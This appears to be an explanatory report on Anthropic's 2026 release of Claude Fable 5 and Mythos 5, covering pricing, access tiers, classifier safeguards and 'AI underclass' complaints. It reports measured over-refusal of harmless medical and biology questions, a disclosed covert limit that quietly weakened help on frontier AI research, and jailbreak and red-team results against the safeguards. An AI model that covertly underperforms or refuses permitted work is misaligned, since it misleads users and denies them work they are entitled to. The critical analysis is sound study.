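# Claude Fable 5: Its Guardrails, Its Price, and the Fear of a Permanent AI Underclass

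## What Anthropic released in June 2026, and to whom

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a large language model that reads and writes text and computer code. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld models of this class from the public because they were skilled at breaking into computer systems. The public version had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, and it cost twice as much as that model. Anthropic gave approved organisations the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Within a day, some users were calling the release a preview of AI inequality and the start of a "permanent underclass", a group that AI leaves economically behind with no way to rise again.

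Fable 5 was a frontier model when it was released, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. People pay for such models by subscription or by metered use. A subscription costs a fixed sum a month or a year and allows use up to a limit. Anthropic lists Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans for individuals, and Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. Developers who build Claude into their own software instead pay a metered price per token, often called the API price after the programming interface that connects their software to the model. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. Input tokens (what the user sends) cost less than output tokens (what the model writes).

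### The model Anthropic held back in April

Anthropic's older tiers are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in rising order of price and capability. On 7 April 2026 the company announced a model above Opus, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a document of test results, attributes the decision largely to cybersecurity. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human steering.

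Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and chained them together to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The same skill can help defenders find and fix flaws or help attackers break in.

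According to the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. The April decision was therefore about cyberattacks and had little to do with biology, a subject on which many of Fable 5's users were later blocked.

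Through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. After using up an initial free allowance, they were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. When it released Claude Opus 4.8 later that spring, it told customers to expect Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks".

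### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. A spokesperson told Semafor that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow". Anthropic said in its launch post of 9 June that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where the safeguards are never triggered. The difference would not show on most subjects, such as accounting, but a virologist would notice it quickly.

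The safeguards that matter here are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 and the user gets a notice of the switch. At launch they covered these subjects:

- Cybersecurity, including the exploitation of software flaws and offensive hacking tasks more broadly.
- Biology and chemistry, where Anthropic chose for the time being to hand over most requests, dangerous or not.
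- Distillation, the practice of training a competing model on a stronger model's outputs. Here the classifiers look for attempts to extract Fable 5's abilities in bulk.

The biology rule was much wider than Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough for a model that could do real laboratory design work. It said it had prioritized speed, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the block would catch some harmless requests at first and that the company would work on that after launch.

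Mythos 5 has only some of its safeguards lifted, and which ones depends on the user. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the Glasswing partners. It also planned a separate program for a small number of life scientists, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's launch post called the model in this program Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, but both names refer to the same underlying model.

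### The terms announced on 9 June

Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was twice the price of Opus 4.8 ($5 and $25), the previous top public model, and less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's price list gives the example of an hour of coding that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, or roughly 37,500 words in and 11,000 out. Those tokens cost about 63 cents at Opus 4.8's rates, $1.25 at Fable 5's and about $3.13 at Mythos Preview's. This comparison assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for the job, which Anthropic disputes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Penn as saying that customers would see a "lower overall cost per task" because Fable 5 is better. That may be true of long, hard jobs, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, and the claim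 offers little to customers whose tasks Opus 4.8 could already do.

Axios called Fable 5 Anthropic's most expensive release yet. That is wrong even if Mythos Preview does not count as a release, because Anthropic lists the older Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens. Fable 5 cost more than its immediate predecessor but less than the company's best model from about a year earlier.

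Subscribers got different terms from developers. From 9 to 22 June, the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans included Fable 5 at no extra cost. Anthropic planned to remove it from those plans on 23 June, after which subscribers would need to buy prepaid usage credits on top of their monthly fee to use it. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that credits are charged at standard API rates.

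Anthropic gave the reason as capacity. It expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", and it aimed to restore Fable 5 as a standard part of the plans once it had enough computing power. It set no date for that. (Events overtook the plan for 23 June, since the model was offline by then.)

Anthropic would also keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, so that it could spot new attacks and find requests that the classifiers had wrongly flagged. It promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. The rule may not have mattered much to private users, but a business that had promised its own clients to leave no copies with suppliers might be unable to use the model at any price. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*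 (2026) that the policy carried "real costs" with customers.

The launch terms came to this:

| User | Version | Terms as of 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People on the Free plan | Neither | No access |
| Subscribers (Pro, Max, Team, seat-based Enterprise) | Fable 5 | No extra cost until 22 June; usage credits from 23 June |
| API developers and Enterprise customers billed by use | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 per million tokens from the first day |
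| Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, cybersecurity safeguards lifted | $10 / $50 per million tokens, by approval only |
| Selected life scientists | The same model, biology and chemistry safeguards lifted | Promised "soon", for a small number |
| Other security organisations | Fable 5 for now | Could apply for Mythos 5 once a trusted access programme opened |

The first row still held in December: Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* confines every Fable model to paid plans.

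### From April to December 2026

The launch terms lasted three days before the US government intervened. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates when access returned.

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Glasswing partners.
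- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the partners.
- 12 June: The government bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone.
- 26 June: The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifts the export controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 comes back for users worldwide.
- 20 July: Fable 5 becomes a standard part of Max plans and premium Team seats, while Pro subscribers need credits.
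- 1 September: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- 6 October: Anthropic expands its verification programme for security professionals to three tiers of access.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and cuts the price.
- 7 December: Usage credits bought from this date on generally expire after 12 months.

The July change reached subscribers in a notice that Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, quoted on his blog.

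Both later versions kept the June design but changed the safeguards or the price. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model, and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) says the same about 5.2. The base price stayed the same with 5.1, but Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt far fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the price fell by a fifth with 5.2, to $8 and $40.

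### Four complaints in one word

People who wrote about an "underclass" in June objected to several things at once. The objections have different causes, so a remedy for one may not resolve the others.

Some of the anger was about safeguards blocking harmless work. Whether a user was blocked had nothing to do with wealth. A well-funded biologist could be blocked every day, while a novelist on the cheapest paid plan might never be. Anthropic had conceded before anyone complained that its classifiers would catch harmless requests, so the remaining dispute is over how many they caught, whose they were, and how fast the number fell.

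Some people complained that the model cost too much, but whether it seemed expensive depended on the comparison. It cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. However, anyone with a credit card could buy access to a Mythos-class model in June, which no private person could do at any price in April. The planned removal from subscriptions probably bothered people more than the price per token, because it would have replaced a fixed monthly bill with an open-ended one.

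A third grievance was that approved institutions got a better version. People often conflated this with the price, but Mythos 5 cost the same per token as Fable 5. The barrier was approval, so a price cut would not help a security researcher outside the programme. Anthropic chose the participants in consultation with the US government, and Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a standard way to apply. The gap between the public and the partners had been wider in April and May, when the partners had Mythos Preview and everybody else had Opus. The release narrowed that gap but made it easier to see by giving the two versions separate names.

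The last complaint is that the gap will stay, and it is the only one to which the word "permanent" applies. Blocked requests, a high price and a closed programme could all have been real on 9 June and gone a year later. Anthropic said it intended to reduce false alarms, return Fable 5 to the subscription plans and widen access to Mythos 5, but it made the return depend on capacity and committed to no dates. Even a short gap could cause lasting inequality if people with the better model used a few months' lead to gain money, customers or positions that others could not later win back.

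## User posts and press reports: what people said in the first days

The two phrases that turned Fable 5's launch into a story about class came from two anonymous posts, one on X and one on Reddit. Two technology sites picked them up on 10 June, the day after the release.

### Where the two phrases came from

Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* quoted an X user who had written on the night of the release, "The permanent underclass everyone keeps tweeting about has a start date now: June 23." The switch to usage credits was planned for that date. Gizmodo did not name the user and quoted nobody else who used the phrase "permanent underclass."

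Most of the complaints in Gizmodo's article were practical. Within hours of the release, Reddit users were reporting that the model refused harmless requests. "Completely unusable right now," one wrote, hoping that Anthropic would relax the guardrails in a week or two. Another, on the $200-a-month Max plan, said the model used about 2% of the plan's allowance a minute, though similar work with Opus 4.8 had never come close to the limit. Gizmodo itself, rather than any of the users it quoted, raised the larger fear that developers and companies with money would pull ahead of those who had to use cheaper models, and that the gap would widen as the models improved.

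In its headline Gizmodo blamed the safeguards for the fear, but the X user was writing about the price.

TechRadar's *Anthropic spent months saying Mythos was too dangerous to release* quoted the same Reddit post about 2% a minute. It also quoted a user who called the release a "preview of AI inequality", because "the public gets the 'safe' version. Trusted institutions get the dangerous/useful version." TechRadar presented this as a complaint about cybersecurity refusals, though the user seems to have objected mainly to institutions getting something the public could not have. The quotation appeared under the heading "A positive reception", and TechRadar reported that users were pleased overall. Other early reviews support that. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, called the model "something of a beast" after five and a half hours with it, though he also found it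 slow and expensive.

Nerdschalk, a small technology site, gave a longer version of the Reddit remark in *Fable 5 Samples, Comparison, Reviews and Opinions*. According to the article, the user wrote that Fable 5 felt "less like a model launch and more like a preview of AI inequality". Nerdschalk called the post "widely upvoted" but gave no vote count or username, though it did give usernames for several other Reddit posts.

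The claim that early users saw an underclass forming rests mainly on one stranger on X and another on Reddit. At least one person, Brian Heligman, used the word under his own name. His Claude account had stored so much about biotechnology that the classifiers sent even the question "Will you answer any questions of mine" to Opus 4.8. "Is this the underclass?" he asked. The remark appears in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a large collection of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Heligman was complaining about the safeguards, so people were already using the word for two different problems.

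The X user was right that people kept tweeting about a permanent underclass. US Senator Elizabeth Warren had used the phrase on 3 June, in a post calling for a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centers. *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, a study by Pulsar, a firm that sells social media analysis, looked at posts containing the phrase. Anthropic accounted for nearly 26% of all mentions of companies and people in those posts, and the word "fable" came up 972 times. The posts Pulsar quoted run from December 2025 to August 2026, so the 972 is not a count of launch reactions, and Pulsar gave no total to compare it with.

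Pulsar also found that people often used the phrase as a joke. "Welcome to the permanent underclass" had become a stock punchline. Others applied the phrase to mortgage rates or used it to promote cryptocurrencies. The post about 23 June reads to me like the same kind of joke, with some real annoyance behind it.

The switch to credits did not happen on that date because Fable 5 was offline by then. After the model returned, Anthropic included it in most paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit, and postponed the switch until after that.

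### Writers who took the complaint further

Victor Taelin, a programmer who builds a system for running code called HVM, was among the most impressed and most worried early users. He had already set 32 GPT-5 agents to work on speeding up his program for about 20 hours each, and then given Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 eight hours. In two hours, Fable 5 sped up one benchmark by 1,770% and the average by 22%, and found a subtle bug in code Taelin had written himself. In his post, which thezvi reproduced, Taelin called inequality the most realistic of the ways AI could go terribly wrong, and "the one Anthropic seems to be the least concerned about". He praised OpenAI for promising "personal AGI for everyone".

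Taelin had not yet checked that the optimization was correct when he wrote this. If it was, his test shows that the gap between models could be very large when an expert uses them on a hard problem. It is much weaker evidence about inequality, since he had full use of the model and did not explain who would lose access to it or how.

About a day after the release, Armen Berjikly wrote in *Superintelligence, Sold Separately* that rich and poor companies used to compete for talent but put up with the same software. Now, Berjikly argued, "the level of intelligence you can access depends on who you are". Berjikly had run into refusals several times in a day of ordinary work, yet thought Anthropic's caution was probably right.

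Berjikly also expected budgets to divide users, with finance chiefs having more say than AI labs or politicians over who got the best models. Finance chiefs would give the best model to engineering and sales and last year's model to legal. Berjikly predicted that good engineers would leave employers who saved money on models, and that job applicants would ask which models they would get. The essay's history is too neat, because large companies have always bought software that small ones could not afford. But its prediction about budgets is specific enough to test, and it describes a divide between colleagues as well as between companies.

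The newsletter writer adlrocha, in *AI inequality*, made the fullest case on 14 June. The author had once wanted to work in machine learning but could not afford the computing power for experiments, and ended up in cryptography, where a laptop was enough. People in that position were "GPU-poor", after the graphics processors that AI runs on. Fable 5, in this account, was making people "token-poor" instead, and three tiers were forming:

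- Researchers inside the major labs, with unrestricted models and almost unlimited computing power.
- Professionals and companies who can pay for metered use, expensive subscriptions or a computer able to run open-weight models, which starts at about $2,000. That is within reach of a software engineer in London but not of a researcher in Lagos or Bogotá.
- Everyone else, from users of free versions to people who cannot afford even those.

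adlrocha saw a business strategy behind the launch: offer the model briefly to everyone, let people come to depend on it, then charge by use. Part of the case rests on a mistake, the claim that Anthropic collects users' data for training, which the company had promised not to do.

In the essay, adlrocha calls the tiers "structural rather than temporary", but also describes how open models and cheaper cloud computing had considerably narrowed the old GPU gap, which suggests the tiers could be temporary. adlrocha expected restrictions like Anthropic's to push people to build alternatives again, but was unsure whether open-weight models could catch up fast enough.

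Better-known critics objected to hidden limits on the model. Anthropic had disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would quietly give weaker help to people doing frontier AI development, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so that "power imbalance increases". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows down science. Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, but Howard's complaint about power still applied because outsiders still could not use the model for work that Anthropic's staff could.

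The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quoted an unnamed developer, earning about $2,500 a month, who objected to the price. Another developer had estimated that heavy use of Fable 5 at metered rates would cost around $20,000 a month. "Nobody I know would pay that," the first wrote, arguing that a company could hire ten more developers for the money.

Sorted by the four complaints, the voices line up like this:

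| Voice | Complaint |
|---|---|
| X user quoted by Gizmodo | Price; a lasting gap, perhaps in jest |
| Reddit user quoted by TechRadar | Better version for approved institutions; safeguards |
| Heligman | Safeguards |
| Taelin | Inequality in general, closest to a lasting gap |
| Berjikly | Safeguards, approval and above all price |
| adlrocha | All four |
| Howard | Safeguards on AI research; better access for insiders; a growing gap |
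| Neyshabur | Safeguards on research; concentration of access |
| Developer on $2,500 a month | Price |

Only adlrocha argued at any length that the gap would last.

### The replies

In a comment quoted by Gizmodo, one Redditor responded to the complaint about price by saying that giving everyone unlimited use of the most expensive model made as much sense as giving airline customers "unlimited private jet flights because they paid for an airline membership". That is a fair point about cost, but it doesn't address the complaint about approval.

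Gizmodo suggested that scarce computing power mattered at least as much as safety in Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. A surge of developers running long jobs could overload the company, so it made sense to release the model in stages. Scarcity may help explain the switch to credits and the small number of users in April, but it cannot explain why Mythos 5 stayed closed in June, when Anthropic had just opened the same underlying model to every paying customer.

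thezvi replied to blocked users that falling back to Opus 4.8 left them exactly where they would have been if Anthropic had never released Fable 5. This is mostly right in absolute terms, but people worried about inequality care about relative position. A biologist who is left with Opus 4.8 while programmers get a much better tool is worse off relative to them.

Some users doubted that most people were missing much without Fable 5. The economist Mike Konczal wrote that it was "not a notable improvement for elder millennial dads vibe coding their apps", though it was adding to his technical economics work. (Vibe coding means building programs by describing them to an AI.) Reviewers at the media company Every found that highly adept users thought the model changed what was possible on their hardest tasks, while less experienced users struggled to find a use for it. Both remarks are in thezvi's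 collection. If they hold more widely, the average subscriber would have lost little if Fable 5 had been taken away in June, and skill would have divided people before price did. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) described a similar "class divide" a month later, in which power users were experiencing a revolution while the average person had a smarter search bar and a faster inbox.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that several heavy users at the firm lost patience with nonsensical refusals and tried OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which they ended up preferring to Opus 4.8.

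### How far the posts can be trusted

The Decoder reported that a medical physicist complained in a forum, "I use the word nuclear a lot." It is easy to see how a filter might make the model useless for that job. A single post like this can show that a grievance exists and what it is about, but not how many people share it. Users who hit a refusal also have more reason to write about it than users who don't.

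Two news sites quoted the 2%-a-minute report, but neither quoted anyone who had found the limits sufficient, which shows how much coverage can depend on which posts journalists find. Jeff Ketchersid, who was on the same top plan, told thezvi that the limits were "quite generous". He had used Claude even more than he had with Opus and had not run out. Both users may have been telling the truth about different work.

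Impressions of whole threads are not much more reliable. The Decoder called the guardrails the most common complaint "by far", while StartupTalky ranked the classifiers second. Such rankings depend on which threads the writer read and whether the writer counted one angry user with many replies once or many times.

The best count of early reactions comes from app stores. McGregor (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, analyzed 15,514 reviews of the Claude apps from 15 May to 14 June. Only 64 of them, about 0.4%, mentioned Fable or Mythos. Of those, 57.8% gave one star and 31.3% gave five. The common subjects were subscriptions, payment and access. Many reviewers liked the model and were angry at losing it, and some had upgraded specifically to use it. Most of the reviews came after the shutdown, so even this count is weak evidence of how people felt between 9 and 12 June. McGregor co-founded Appbot,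 which sells the software used for the analysis.

A follow-up, *Claude Fable 5 Came Back. Users Had a Different Complaint* (McGregor, 2026), covers the weeks after the model returned. It found 146 reviews mentioning Fable among 11,090 from July. Of those 146, 58.9% were negative and 17.8% positive, compared with 33% and 52% for the app as a whole. Reviewers now objected to paying credits on top of a subscription, and some reported that harmless prompts had switched them to another model. These are the first two complaints, and they were evidently common among the people who reviewed Fable 5, though that group is tiny and self-selected.

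By contrast, *Claude US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive* (2026), a university course report with a much larger data set, classed 46% of US posts about Claude from January 2024 to August 2026 as positive and 23% as negative. Its search terms included Opus, Sonnet and Haiku but not Fable or Mythos, so a post that mentioned only "Claude Fable 5" would not have matched. The report warns that one person may have written several of the posts and that they are not a probability sample.

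The software inferred that 84% of the posters were men and 66% were interested in computing. Common words in their profiles included "founder", "engineer" and "investor". The quotations from launch week are consistent with this, since most came from people who had Fable 5 and wanted more of it, several of them on a $200 plan. People who could not afford any paid plan had no refusals or used-up allowances to post about, so the evidence for an AI underclass includes almost nothing from the people most likely to end up in it.

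## How the guardrails work and how often they stop harmless work

Many of the refusals that annoyed Fable 5's first users were deliberate. Anthropic had set the model's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, because some dangerous requests look almost the same. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and said after the launch that it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On average the safeguards interrupted fewer than one session in twenty, but researchers who asked the model medical questions in July lost between 8% and 99% of the answers, depending on the test.

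### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer using Anthropic's app asks Fable 5 to look for security holes in a login page. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a check for cybersecurity in two stages, which would run like this:

1. While Fable 5 processes the request, a probe scans the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The probe screens all traffic.
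2. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, Fable 5 answers. Otherwise the conversation goes on to a classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained on forbidden exchanges and simulated attacks.
3. The classifier's verdict and the probe's together settle whether the system blocks Fable 5.
4. After a block, the app sends the request to Opus 4.8, which answers instead, and a notice tells the programmer which model replied.

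At launch, this programmer would probably have ended up with Opus 4.8, because looking for vulnerabilities was one of the ambiguous tasks Anthropic chose to block, even though defenders do it every day.

The classifiers also check what Fable 5 writes, so a block can come late in a job. On ExploitBench, a test in which models attack known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The safeguards can also switch a harmless project to another model partway through. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that this happened on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

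When the guardrails block a request made through the API, the developer's program by default receives a refusal with a category attached, rather than an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page of developer documentation, explains that the refusal arrives as a successful response, not as an error. A program that doesn't check for it may show its users a blank. Developers can switch on an automatic retry with another model, and they pay nothing for a request that the system refuses before Fable 5 writes anything. Willison observed on launch day that the guardrails went off often enough for Anthropic to have built new API features around them.

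The same harmless question could therefore get a decent answer from Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's app and no answer in a small company's product. Most independent researchers test through the API, so their refusal rates measure how often the classifiers fire rather than how often app users get no reply.

### Why Anthropic chose these subjects

Anthropic's cybersecurity guardrails cover offensive security work in general, not only writing exploits, because Mythos-class models can carry out several parts of an attack in a row, such as scouting a network, finding a flaw, and moving from one machine to the next. In the company's own tests, an automated attacker built to extract help with short, mostly simple hacking tasks succeeded on 57% of them with Opus 4.8 and on 5% with Fable 5.

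In biology and chemistry, Anthropic worried that well-funded groups would seek help with dangerous research. Its main example of how the model could help them involved adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, despite having no training for the task. The skill is useful for designing treatments but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

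The system card also describes an exercise in which six biologists, three generalists and three specialists, each worked with an expert in language models to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the generalists' teams outscored all three specialists' teams. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result helps explain why Anthropic thought the model might substitute for scarce expertise.

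Telling harmless biology requests from harmful ones is also hard in principle. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help early in that project would have looked much like one from someone who wanted to poison people. Anthropic launched with its broad block because it did not want to wait for a classifier that could tell such cases apart.

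The distillation classifier exists for a different reason, since the individual answers it blocks need not be dangerous. Anthropic worries that a competitor could use them to copy the model and release the copy without safeguards. The company says it has caught large-scale distillation attempts by developers in authoritarian countries. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's revenue, which makes the safety argument harder for outsiders to judge than the one about viruses.

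### What "under 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic said at launch that, in early data, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including the justified ones. The share of sessions that the classifiers wrongly interrupted therefore cannot be higher than that. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, still called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

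Even if only a small share of sessions trigger a fallback, a large share of users can experience one. Suppose each session has exactly a 5% chance of a fallback, independent of the others. Someone who used Fable 5 once every working day would have about 20 sessions in a month. The chance of completing all 20 without a fallback is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one.

A user's sessions are not independent, because people keep asking about the same subjects. So with the same 5% average, fewer than 64% of users would see a fallback in 20 sessions, but those who did would see more of them.

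A second illustration, also with invented numbers, shows why most flags would be false even if the classifiers were very good. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, the classifiers catch 99% of those, and they flag 4% of harmless sessions. Out of a million sessions:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 39,996 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 40,095 |

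Only 99 of the 40,095 flags are correct, about 1 in 400, because attackers are rare. Catching the hundredth attacker would barely change that ratio, but flagging 0.4% of harmless sessions instead of 4% would raise it to about 1 in 41.

At these odds, a flag is almost no evidence that the user is malicious. That is a good reason to answer with a weaker model rather than, say, suspend accounts. The illustration is a little unfair to Anthropic, though, because it counts every flagged session without a malicious user as a mistake. Anthropic also intends to stop some honest users, such as a defender who asks for a working exploit that an attacker could use equally well.

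Whether catching one attacker justifies 400 interruptions depends on what the attacker could have done, and on that point the two sides mostly don't address each other's arguments. Anthropic's defence, like thezvi's reply to blocked users, compares the safeguards with having no Fable 5 at all. In August the company estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Even thezvi was annoyed that Fable 5 would not discuss its own system card, which has long passages on hacking and biological weapons.

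The interruptions did provide some protection, though the best-known figure for it needs qualifying. Anthropic reported over 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak, meaning a single bypass that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. According to the system card, the company estimated those hours from about 100,000 attempts in a public contest to break Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic noted that participants faced several limits that real attackers would not.

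The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief initial test. Later tests also found weaknesses, and one of those findings led to the government's order of 12 June. Anthropic had said from the start that perfect robustness was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make bypasses take enough time and resources that they could be caught.

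### Whose work the classifiers stop

The safeguards could interrupt an average of 5% of sessions and still make the tool useless to some professions. If biologists and security workers accounted for 4% of all sessions, and the safeguards interrupted every one of those and 1% of everybody else's, the overall rate would be just under 5%. Over 20 sessions, a biologist would have 20 fallbacks, while a user outside the two fields would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

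Reports from launch week are similar. Silicon Canals described tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which Fable 5 passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the classifier fired in Claude Code on practically the first turn of new sessions, even when the only input was "Hello". The classifier was probably reacting to background material that Claude Code had loaded along with the greeting, as seems to have happened to Heligman with his stored biotechnology notes.

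Anthropic's own test of harmless requests doesn't show how often the classifiers divert such requests from Fable 5. The company gave the model sensitive but acceptable prompts in seven languages and reported that it declined 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% in the app. These results suggest that Fable 5 itself rarely refuses harmless requests. But the prompts came from the 16 areas of Anthropic's general usage policy, and the company ran the test with model switching turned on, so a prompt that Opus 4.8 answered instead presumably didn't count as declined.

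Independent evaluators got much higher numbers, and the numbers depend on the subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected several from before the June shutdown:

- Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks.
- Vals AI, another testing firm, found that it refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

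Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the safeguards triggered a fallback, the pass rate was 17.6%. Fallbacks therefore appear to remove most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, though the tasks that triggered them may differ in difficulty from the rest.

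### Medical questions

The most detailed measurements come from medicine. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, an observational study of Fable 5's first deployment, notes that audits of medical AI have focused on models that are too permissive and have rarely measured how often models decline questions that are safe to answer.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Fable 5 and three other models eight sets of questions with fixed answer keys. They counted refusals separately from wrong answers. On the four text sets, the other models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5) refused at most 0.4% of the questions. Fable 5's results on those sets were:

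| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5's score, refusals as failures | Fable 5's score on questions it answered | Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist board exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| RareBench (rare diseases; right diagnosis ranked first) | 99.4% | 0.4% | Only 6 scored answers | 27.4% |

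On the first three tests, Fable 5 was the best model in the study whenever it answered. Its refusals had little to do with difficulty. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly. The refused MedQA questions were mostly about basic science, such as how a drug acts on the body, rather than anything a doctor would recognise as dangerous. Basic science accounted for 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused, but only 45.1% of those it answered. A classifier built to catch laboratory biology would be likely to make this kind of error.

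RareBench gives a model a list of a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. It refused 99.7% of the cases in a subset full of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only 48.8% in a subset whose answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper presents these rates as results of the original prompt, but they match the repeat's total of 1,011 refusals, so they almost certainly come from the repeat. These results suggest that Fable 5 would have helped paediatricians less than rheumatologists, for reasons unrelated to their patients.

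Okonkwo and colleagues also reported, as a discrepancy, that no refused question reached Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the API works this way unless a developer turns fallback on. The study therefore overstates what a doctor using the app would have lost, since Opus 4.8 would probably have answered. The loss would then be the difference between the two models' scores, which was about 13 points on the specialist exams.

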